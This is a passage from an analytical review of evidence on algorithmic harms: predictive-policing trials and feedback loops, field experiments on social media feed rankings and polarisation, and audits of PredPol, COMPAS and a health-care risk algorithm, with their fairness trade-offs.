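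No randomised trial of a crime forecast seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The nearest is a trial by Thames Valley Police in England, summarised in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Testing application-based tasking and hotspots policing* (2025). It tested patrols and a phone app that directed officers to hot spots of violent crime, but not a forecasting algorithm. Officers spent far more time in the hot spots, but the 8.74 percent fall in violence was not statistically significant. According to the R Street Institute, a 2024 review of place-based prediction screened 161 studies and found only six that were randomised, took place in the field and checked whether crime had moved elsewhere. A speaker at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) called for more randomised trials.

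### Why the trials and simulations disagree

In the Oakland simulation, patrols would have fallen disproportionately on Black residents. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* found that gaps between neighbourhoods widened within 300 days. The Los Angeles trial detected no ethnic bias from the algorithm. The researchers studied different crimes and made different comparisons, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

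The Oakland simulation used drug crime, much of which is discovered by police, whereas the trials mostly tested forecasts of crimes that victims report, such as burglary, car theft and robbery. The urn model predicts a much weaker feedback loop for reported crime, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues chose serious violence partly for this reason. Brantingham and colleagues accept that "pessimism may be warranted" for forecasts based on arrests or on offences where police have more discretion.

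Deterrence can also counteract the feedback loop. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7 percent of the targeted crimes on days when officers followed the analyst's map and 3.9 percent on days when they followed the algorithm's. Patrols therefore seem to have lowered recorded crime in the boxes, which would lower the next forecast too. But these percentages are based on 46 and 38 crimes, and by a rough calculation they are also compatible with a rise of about a quarter, so they don't rule out the 20 percent increase that Lum and Isaac assumed in Oakland.

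A slow feedback loop would have had little chance to develop during the Los Angeles trial. The trial lasted between 167 and 239 days in each division, and the algorithm learned from the previous 365 days of records, so much of its data came from before the trial. But the trial's length only partly explains its results. The Baltimore simulation produced widening gaps in only 300 days, helped by the high detection rate it assumed.

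The Los Angeles design could also have hidden a feedback loop entirely, because both maps covered the same division and drew on the same crime records. If officers following the algorithm's map on Monday recorded extra crime in its boxes, the analyst could use those records on Tuesday. Both maps could then drift towards the same places, and a comparison of arrests on algorithm days and analyst days would show no difference. The weekly swaps in Pittsburgh have the same drawback.

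Shreveport had more of the conditions for a feedback loop, because the forecast used juvenile arrests as well as reported crime. From the third month, its maps also showed where officers had recently stopped people, and in two districts commanders and analysts used that information to choose where to patrol. However, they also tried not to return to places that officers had just visited, which would weaken a loop. RAND counted the cards that officers filled in after stops, but the police had not collected these systematically before the trial, so RAND had no baseline for judging whether stops had increased.

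### Testing for a runaway loop

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) is the closest thing to a field test of the feedback loop. It examines how patrols affected police records in an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, the police there added burglary to the crimes that PredPol forecast, so some boxes disappeared from officers' maps. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, which let Jabri compare boxes that officers received with similar ones they no longer received.

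Sending officers to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 offences per 1,000 boxes. There was weaker evidence that it also increased recorded traffic incidents. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes go into the forecast. By that reasoning, the feedback should have tended to correct itself in this jurisdiction, because the forecast used serious crimes and left out traffic incidents.

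Racial disparities in arrests nevertheless widened. Arrests of White people for serious violent crimes fell, and arrests of Black people in traffic incidents appeared to rise. Jabri compared patrolled boxes with similar boxes that officers no longer received, whereas the Los Angeles trial compared the algorithm with another map, so both findings could be correct. Jabri's result depends on the two sets of boxes being otherwise similar, because they were not randomly assigned. It also covers only the immediate effect of patrols, not the effect of repeatedly retraining the forecasts.

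A fair test of the whole loop would randomly assign districts, instead of days, to different forecasts and train each district's forecast only on its own records. It would run for several years and include an offence that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug dealing. Some forecasts would be retrained on the raw records, while others would use the correction that Ensign and colleagues proposed. The police would log every patrol and stop, including those that found nothing. Researchers would also need a measure of crime independent of the police, such as a large local survey. If patrols drifted away from the pattern of crime in the survey only in the districts using raw records, that would be strong evidence of a runaway loop.

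Police might reasonably refuse to let a forecast they suspected of bias direct drug enforcement for years. A safer test would be to run a second forecast in the background, trained without the crimes that patrols discovered, and check whether the two diverged. This would show how much patrol discoveries were shifting the forecast, but not which forecast was closer to actual crime.

Nobody appears to have run either test. Mohler and colleagues suggested accounting for this feedback by adding patrol times and locations to forecasting models. According to the National Institute of Justice, RAND's researchers recommended that future studies consider how forecasts might change once police act on them.

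## Field experiments on recommendation feeds

Researchers have run some experiments on recommendation feeds with a platform's help, and others by paying volunteers to change a setting or install a browser extension that can rearrange or hide posts before they reach the screen. Extensions let outsiders test rankings that no company offers, but those described here work only on desktop computers, and most people read their feeds on phones.

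### Do people want what the feed shows them?

In February 2023, researchers compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts from followed accounts first. For each of 806 US users, they collected the first ten tweets from each feed. The users then rated the tweets from both feeds in random order.

When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than tweets from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Of those political tweets, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 percent in the chronological feed. These results fit the theory of proxies fairly well, since engagement was a passable guide to what people wanted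 across all tweets but a poor one for political tweets.

As a possible remedy, the researchers simulated ranking posts by what people say they want, picking each user's ten best-rated tweets from the 20 or so they had collected. The resulting feed was less angry and less hostile, but largely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It removed attacks on the reader's own side and kept attacks on opponents. Twitter's algorithm had shown people more from the other side than the chronological feed did, at 16 percent of political tweets against 11 percent, so ranking by stated preference could create more of an echo chamber than ranking by engagement. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favor of the less hostile one avoided this problem in the simulation and satisfied users just as well. However, choosing among 20 tweets is weak evidence of what would happen on a platform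 that chooses among thousands.

People can also approve of a feed that misleads them. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an online experiment in which 1,000 Americans stated their beliefs on six topics, read feeds of three posts and stated their beliefs again. One ranking favoured posts that the reader's own political side had approved of. It left beliefs more polarised and less accurate than any other ranking did, yet participants rated its posts as more insightful. The setting was artificial, so the size of the effect means little outside it. Still, a platform that relied on asking users whether posts were worth their time would have missed this problem.

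### Does the feed change political attitudes?

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for up to three months. These users saw a substantially different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Other experiments with Meta limited reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists all of these experiments as finding no effect on political attitudes.

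Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. Of the 4,965 US users in the main sample, 76 percent started on the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest on the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They then compared the users who switched feeds with those who had started on the same feed and stayed there.

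The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Only three are statistically significant, and all three come from switching the algorithm on. They are the effects on engagement, political views and followed accounts.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
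| Partisanship and polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 |

An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Among people who switched the algorithm on, 25 percent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift seems to have happened mainly among Republicans and independents. The estimate for switching on is based on only about 1,200 people, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21. By a rough calculation, the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off is still larger than chance would easily produce.

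Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people keep following. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20 percent more common in the algorithmic feed, and posts by political activists were 27 percent more common, while posts from news organisations were 58 percent less common. People who switched the algorithm on started following some of the conservative activists it showed them, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

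People who had used the algorithm before the study had already had time to follow the accounts it promoted, so switching it off removed little of its influence. The same may be true of the Meta experiment, which also switched the algorithm off for existing users. Its result could mean that the algorithm has no political influence, or that its influence came earlier and lasted. In a 2018 experiment, people who stopped using Facebook altogether, and so also stopped seeing posts from the accounts they followed, became less polarised.

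Followed accounts are probably not the whole explanation. Among the 556 people with data, switching the algorithm on raised the share following any conservative account by only 3.7 percentage points, while some attitudes moved more. Opinions may also persist once people have formed them. People who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, so they might respond to an algorithm differently from those who accepted the default. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for measured differences such as age and education, but they could not adjust for personality.

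The rightward shift may also be specific to X in 2023. Researchers need to write the algorithm themselves to test engagement ranking separately from a platform's own choices. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment that did this on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of three feeds. Compared with a chronological feed, one that maximised predicted engagement increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. People using it came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

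### How much comes from the algorithm, and how much from users?

A feed might show someone hateful posts because its algorithm ranks such posts highly or because that person seeks them out. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tried to separate these causes with an experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. From February to December 2023, about 2 million randomly chosen users received randomly selected posts instead of personalised ones, while 6 million kept the usual feed. Kalra analysed 231,814 active users who read Hindi. The main outcome was exposure to posts that an automated classifier rated as abusive, or "toxic", with a focus on attacks on India's Muslim minority.

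Over a month, people with the random feed spent 35 percent less time on the app. They viewed 14 percent fewer posts overall and 27 percent fewer toxic posts. Based on these averages, about half of the drop in toxic posts came from people viewing fewer posts, and the rest came from toxic posts making up a smaller share of what they viewed.

The effect of the random feed depended on how many toxic posts people had been seeing before. Among those with the most previous exposure, people who kept the usual feed saw 38 toxic posts in a month, and those given the random feed saw 49 percent fewer. Among those with the least, the random feed increased the number from 10 to 13. The personalised algorithm had kept some abuse out of their feeds, whereas the random feed gave everyone something close to the average mix.

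Users with the most previous exposure made up for the change by using the app less and, by their own report, spending more time on other platforms. Across all users, the probability of sharing a toxic post after seeing it rose by 18 percent, but the total number of toxic posts shared fell by 20 percent. A survey found no difference in political attitudes and was precise enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points.

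Kalra concludes that existing tastes largely determine what people do online. The abstract of *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* attributes the fall in exposure to toxic posts mainly to reduced use by people more interested in them. This seems to understate the algorithm's role. Among the people with the most previous exposure, total posts viewed fell by 23 percent and toxic posts viewed fell by 49 percent, so the share of toxic posts in what they viewed fell by about a third.

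It is also unclear how much the algorithm had shaped these tastes. Kalra models tastes as fixed, but the algorithm had been choosing what these users saw before the experiment began. If it had helped create a taste for hateful posts, that taste could persist without the algorithm and look like a preference the user had always had. The experiment excluded anyone who joined after it started. Giving new users a random or personalised feed from their first day would better show where such tastes come from.

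Another approach is to leave the ranking unchanged and hide toxic posts after the platform has selected them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested this for six weeks with a browser extension on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. According to ProMarket, the experiment had 742 participants, and the extension hid anything that a classifier predicted at least two in ten people would consider toxic. The extension reduced daily time on Facebook by about 9 percent. A broader index of engagement on the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, and participants spent more time on other platforms such as Reddit.

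Participants' own posts also became less toxic, even though the extension never hid anything they wrote. This is evidence that people partly copy the tone of what they read, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fixed tastes explain nearly everything. The researchers also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to click through to the comments, but some of the toxic posts left people worse off, judging by how much money they wanted for reading similar posts again. Engagement and welfare can therefore diverge in real people, as they do in the models.

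Hiding toxic posts might harm the people it is meant to help. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, tested this in a six-week trial with 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. Hiding toxic posts raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar amount of harmless content had no such effect.

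The researchers think the main reason is loneliness, which also increased. A rude post from a friend still tells the reader what the friend is doing and thinking. In support of this explanation, the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from large accounts, and almost absent among people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics. But the trial was small and the result is surprising. Stray and colleagues changed the feeds of a much larger group and found no effect on well-being, though they mostly moved or replaced posts instead of simply hiding toxic ones. Another trial should confirm the finding before a platform relies on it.

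### Can a different ranking do better?

Chronological and random feeds change many things at once, so they are imprecise tests of whether a better ranking is possible. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested a more targeted change to the X feeds of 1,256 Americans. A language model scored political posts for eight signs of hostility towards opponents or democracy, such as support for political violence, and flagged any post with at least four. Participants used X normally for three days. For the next week, a browser extension moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. Each group had its own control group.

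Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Surveys inside the feed also showed changes in anger and sadness, but these had faded by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on engagement, though The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave slightly fewer likes.

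Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects last. Their trial included 9,386 people and ran on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months from September 2024. It compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives:

- moving up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- moving up the same posts while moving down insults and outrage;
- replacing political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans;
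- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected people in both parties to value;
- adding news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views.

Together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over recent decades, so the change would offset around two and a half years of growth. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling less warm towards their own party, which not everyone would consider an improvement. The effect on the researchers' main index of polarisation was tiny, at 0.027 standard deviations. The second and fifth alternatives had the clearest effects, at 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations.

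Stray and colleagues measured ten main outcomes, which raises the odds that at least one would appear to change by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the fall in polarisation because Piccardi and colleagues found a similar result. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on empathy for the other party, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

The changes to the feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. If X had already been using the ranking that keeps people longest, any change should have reduced that time. X was apparently showing people more divisive feeds than it needed to hold their attention, so at least one company could have reduced polarisation without losing use. Users' reports of their experiences on the platforms worsened slightly, by 0.038 standard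 deviations, mostly because of the added news and the posts that contradicted stereotypes. The ranking that moved insults down did not significantly worsen these reports.

The third feed in the Bluesky experiment reduced the reach of people who post very often and made toxic posts less likely to appear. Its users saw less toxic and outraged content than those with the engagement feed, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results might differ on a more politically mixed platform.

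### When the recommender learns from the remedy

A platform that adds a protective message to its feed also gives its recommender new data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign against late-night use on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user once they had been shown one reminder.

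Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from this group with 100,000 whose feeds had no boost. About 18 percent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the second. During the campaign, the first group's late-night use was 14.75 percent higher than the second's, and its total use was 2.18 percent higher. Eight weeks later, after the boost had ended, its late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher.

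Their explanation resembles the problem of selective labels in lending. A recommender that rarely shows someone a type of video gets few reactions to it, so it never learns that the person would enjoy more. The reminders exposed people to celebrity videos they would not otherwise have seen, and the recommender showed them more after their reactions revealed an interest. For eight weeks after the campaign, people in the first group received a higher proportion of videos about games, anime, sport and celebrities, and less news.

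The experiment showed a rise in use, but the explanation for it is an inference. Videos about games increased more than videos about celebrities, which is odd if the reminders mainly revealed an interest in celebrities. Some people may also have stayed up because they liked the reminders. But two months of altered recommendations are hard to explain unless the recommender had adapted to something people did during the campaign.

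Recommenders do not learn from every intervention. In the 2022 trial, where an extension hid toxic posts, the platforms' algorithms kept selecting as much toxic content for participants as before. An intervention that gets people to react to new content seems more likely to retrain a recommender than one that only hides posts. A platform testing a protective message should therefore measure both what the recommender shows people and what they do, and should keep measuring after the message stops.

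### What these experiments miss

All these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of a platform's users, which gave creators little reason to post differently. If a platform ranked insults lower for everyone, politicians and journalists who want an audience might become more civil. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits in that case. Creators might instead learn to write posts that score well for compassion but are no less divisive, as Goodhart's law would predict. Changing the feed for everyone in randomly chosen regions would capture some of these reactions, although posts and arguments cross regional borders.

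These trials also did not measure all the toxic content that people saw on other platforms after they left the Indian app or spent less time on Facebook. A rule that covered every large platform would leave such users fewer places to go.

The experiments also provide little evidence about children. Piccardi et al. and Stray et al. recruited only adults, and the average participant in the X experiment was about 50. The results can't settle the claims about harm to young users that have reached the courts.

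None of the trials followed people for years. Six months is long for an experiment, but many people have used these platforms for much longer, and habits or friendships may change slowly. Kalra's experiment ran for most of 2023, but its main results cover a single month.

Average effects can hide rare but serious harm. If a feed pushed one user in 10,000 into a crisis, a trial of 9,386 people would probably include one such person at most, and researchers couldn't distinguish that case from coincidence. On a platform with a billion users, the same rate would put 100,000 people in crisis.

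## Audits of systems in use

Auditors have obtained the outputs of systems in use through public records requests, test accounts and, in PredPol's case, an unsecured server. They often look for disparities, which are differences in how a system treats groups of people. A disparity may be evidence of harm, but auditors usually need information beyond the outputs to decide whether it is.

### Where PredPol predicted crime

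Lum and Isaac had to simulate PredPol's predictions for Oakland. Reporters later found the company's actual predictions through a link on the Los Angeles police department's website. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), a joint investigation with Gizmodo, covers 5.9 million predictions for 38 US police and sheriff's departments between February 2018 and January 2021.

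The reporters divided each department's area into census block groups, which are clusters of blocks with about 600 to 3,000 residents. They compared the residents of the whole area with those of the 5 percent of block groups with the most predictions and the 5 percent with the fewest. The table uses the results The Markup (2021) published with its full method.

| Group | Departments where the group's share was above average in the most-targeted places | Departments where it was above average in the least-targeted places |
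|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Latino residents | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| White residents | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 |

Households earning less than $45,000 a year were over-represented in the most-targeted places in 27 departments. On average, the Black share of the population was 28 percent higher in those places than in the whole area, which would raise a share of 20 percent to about 26 percent. Across all block groups, the number of predictions correlated only weakly with the Black population, with a median correlation of 0.16.

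A block group is much larger than one of PredPol's 500-foot boxes, so these figures may miss part of the pattern. The reporters looked more closely at 46 mostly White block groups whose population had changed little since the 2010 census. In 36 of them, the predictions fell most often on blocks with higher percentages of Black or Latino residents. The large units also meant that, in Farmers Branch, Texas, the analysis counted many predictions for car parks and shops in affluent White neighbourhoods as predictions about the people living nearby.

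PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data incomplete and erroneous. He said that some reports dated from after departments had stopped using the software, but the reporters had already removed predictions from outside the contract dates. He also said that the police in Jacksonville, Texas, had set up too many shifts and so received the same predictions more than once. The reporters kept the repeated predictions because the department had received them.

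MacDonald's more substantial reply was that the software contains no information about race or income, and that places with more boxes were places where residents reported more crime. That may be true, but some groups report crime more often than others. According to US victim surveys, White victims of violent crime are less likely than Black or Latino victims to tell the police, and people earning $50,000 or more report crimes 12 percent less often than those earning $25,000 or less. This gap is far too small to explain directly why some neighbourhoods had no predictions and others had more than 11,000. But a forecast that flags only the top-ranked squares can lead to far more patrols in areas with only slightly more reported crime.

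The forecasts also relied on incidents in police departments' crime records that officers had reported themselves, not only on victims' reports. Four departments used the software to predict drug crimes, against the company's advice. One of them, in Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions. Its police chief did not recall being told to leave such crimes out.

An accurate count of predictions does not show whether a patrol helps or hurts nearby residents. PredPol's founders estimated in 2018 that their algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as White residents. They devised a version that spread patrols more evenly but predicted crime less accurately. MacDonald said that adopting it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods where people were most often victims.

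Whether the disparity harms poor neighbourhoods depends on what officers do when they arrive. If patrols prevent burglaries and do little else, a poor neighbourhood with many boxes is getting a better service than a rich one with none, but its residents may be worse off if patrols mostly lead to stops and arrests for minor offences. There is some evidence of such harm. The Markup cites a 2019 study of New York's Operation Impact, which found that extra policing in hot spots lowered the educational performance of Black boys who lived there.

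### Did the forecasts come true?

An auditor checking a forecast's accuracy has to exclude the map boxes that officers visited, because a patrol might have prevented the predicted crime. Only the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, supplied enough patrol records for this. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares 23,631 predictions for unpatrolled boxes, made between February and December 2018, with the crimes that police later recorded. A prediction counted as correct if the predicted type of crime occurred in the box during the specified shift of about 11 hours. The reporters used boxes 600 feet across to allow for imprecise addresses.

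| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for unpatrolled boxes | 5,722 | about 10,100 |
| Recorded crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Recorded crimes that matched a prediction | 20 | 8 |
| Predictions that came true | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Across all the crime types it covered, the software predicted 34 of 336 recorded crimes. The company, by then called Geolitica and about to close, did not reply to the findings. SoundThinking said it had not bought the code for the prediction model.

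The Markup describes the software as slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which seems fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. Forecasts of rare events nearly always have low hit rates. Wheeler estimates in *Youtube interview with Manny San Pedro on Crime Analysis and Data Science* that even a good model of gun violence would identify people with at most a 10 percent risk over a year, compared with 0.01 percent or less for a typical person.

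Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 465 boxes of the size the reporters used. By a rough calculation, a box picked at random had about a 0.05 percent chance of a robbery or aggravated assault during a shift, so the forecasts were right around ten times as often as random picks would have been. For burglary they were right only about twice as often, and eight matches are too few to be sure of even that difference.

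Random boxes are easy to beat, however, because crime is concentrated in certain places. A better test would compare the forecasts with a map of the previous year's crimes or with officers' own judgment, as the Los Angeles trial did. The Markup did not make that comparison. Ana Lalley, the police chief in Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers there believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

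The forecasts seem to have had no effect on policing in Plainfield. Officials told reporters that they had never used the software to direct patrols, although the department's contract set a first-year fee of $20,500. Records showed officers in only 129 of 23,760 predicted boxes at the predicted time, and officials attributed these visits to coincidence, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023).

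That account changes how to interpret the 2021 investigation's finding that police used force at nearly twice the city's rate per resident in Plainfield's most-targeted block groups. The forecasts could not have caused the higher rate if nobody followed them. More probably, the software flagged places where police were already busy. Similarly, in the 11 departments that released arrest records, arrest rates in predicted areas were about the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day.

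### When two fair tests disagree

Auditors face a different problem with forecasts about individuals, because reasonable tests of fairness can give opposite results. The best-known example is COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. For *Machine Bias*, published by the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. Courts there used the scores in deciding whom to release before trial. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, and "higher risk" means a score of 5 or more.

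| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People who did not reoffend but had a higher-risk score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| People who reoffended but had a low-risk score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| People with a higher-risk score who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Angwin and colleagues concluded from the first two rows that the software was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, relied on the kind of comparison in the third row. It argued that defendants with a higher-risk score were about equally likely to reoffend regardless of race, so a judge could read the score the same way for everyone.

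Both sides can be right if the groups reoffend at different rates. In this invented example, people in both groups have a 60 percent chance of reoffending if they score high and a 30 percent chance if they score low.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 150 of 300 (50%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| High scorers who reoffend | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Low scorers who reoffend | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
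| Non-reoffenders with a high score | 80 of 150 (53%) | 40 of 180 (22%) |
| Reoffenders with a low score | 30 of 150 (20%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |

A given score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in both groups, but among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to get a high score. This is because group A has a higher rate of reoffending, so more of its members get high scores, and the people with high scores always include some who won't reoffend.

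Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that connects these quantities:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high scorers who reoffend. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders with a high score, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders with a low score. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR. For instance, if PPV is 60 percent and FNR is 50 percent in both groups, base rates of 50 and 40 percent produce FPRs of 33 and 22 percent.

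Equalising the error rates would create a different unfairness, because the same score would then indicate a different risk of reoffending in each group. Suppose an adjusted score misclassified 30 percent of reoffenders and 30 percent of non-reoffenders in each group. Then 70 percent of high scorers in group A would reoffend, compared with 61 percent in group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

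Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- among people with a given score, the matching fraction reoffend, in each group separately;
- people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups;
- people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

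A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof applies to risk scores from any source, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's own risk estimates would not avoid the conflict.

In Broward County, the recorded reoffending rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for White defendants. Chouldechova showed that this difference made the imbalance in errors unavoidable if a higher-risk score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Critics had objected that a score of 5 was too low a cut-off for "higher risk", but the imbalance remained at higher cut-offs.

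*Machine Bias* documented a real difference in error rates between Black and White defendants, but that difference is not enough to show that the software treated equally risky people differently. ProPublica's other test came closer to showing this. Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher-risk score than White defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same later reoffending. But the test adjusted for only a few facts, while COMPAS also used answers to a questionnaire.

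Northpointe's defence has a weakness too, because these figures count only new arrests that led to charges, which can miss offences. Suppose that 200 people in each group of the invented example committed new offences, and police caught 75 percent of them in group A and 60 percent in group B. The records would show the 150 and 120 reoffenders in the table. If police were equally likely to catch high and low scorers within each group, 80 percent of high scorers in group A would have reoffended, and all of those in group B. The score would exaggerate group A's risk relative to group B's and still pass the company's test. The Broward County records can't show how far this happened there.

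COMPAS did less well on Northpointe's own test when ProPublica compared men with women. Among people with scores of 8 to 10, 61 percent of men and 47.5 percent of women reoffended within two years. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a mistake in the data behind *Machine Bias*. Some defendants could not have been followed for two years before the article was published, and the dataset kept too many of those who had reoffended. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. It also lowers the share of high scorers who reoffended, but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates at the centre of the dispute.

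Which test matters most depends partly on what happens to people with high scores. If they go to jail, a false positive takes away an innocent person's freedom. If they receive help finding work or treatment, a false negative may be the worse mistake. Officials also choose the cut-off score. Wheeler gives the example of a defendant with a 30 percent chance of committing a crime that would cost society $10,000. The expected cost of release is $3,000, while 90 days in jail would cost $4,700, so by this simple reckoning the court should release the defendant. If jail cost less than $3,000, the court should detain a defendant with the same score.

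When Jorgensen and colleagues asked community representatives, police officers and academics in Britain to assess uses of AI in policing, all four groups that considered predicting individuals' risk of reoffending called it unacceptable. They objected more to the premise than to its execution, so balancing the errors in the predictions would not have satisfied them. The three groups that considered hot spot maps rated them a medium risk.

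### Health spending as a measure of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had a measure of the outcome that was separate from the label, which the COMPAS auditors lacked. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, they studied software that a large US hospital used to choose patients for a programme of extra care for people with the greatest medical needs. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the following year, and the hospital automatically identified those in the top 3 percent as candidates.

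The scores passed a test much like Northpointe's, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But diagnoses and test results showed that, at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. The health system spent an average of about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. A model that predicted spending accurately therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

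To estimate the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black ones until those at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients the hospital selected automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The researchers then trained new models on the same records, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The software's maker confirmed the original problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it found that predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84 percent.

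This is unusually strong evidence that a single design choice caused a disparity, because the disparity shrank when the researchers changed only that choice. The evidence concerns who would be selected, not whether anyone became healthier. The replacement label, a count of conditions, may still underestimate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, because they have fewer diagnoses.

The same fix would be harder for police forecasts, because police departments rarely have an independent measure of crime comparable to the hospital's blood tests.

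### Test accounts and real viewers

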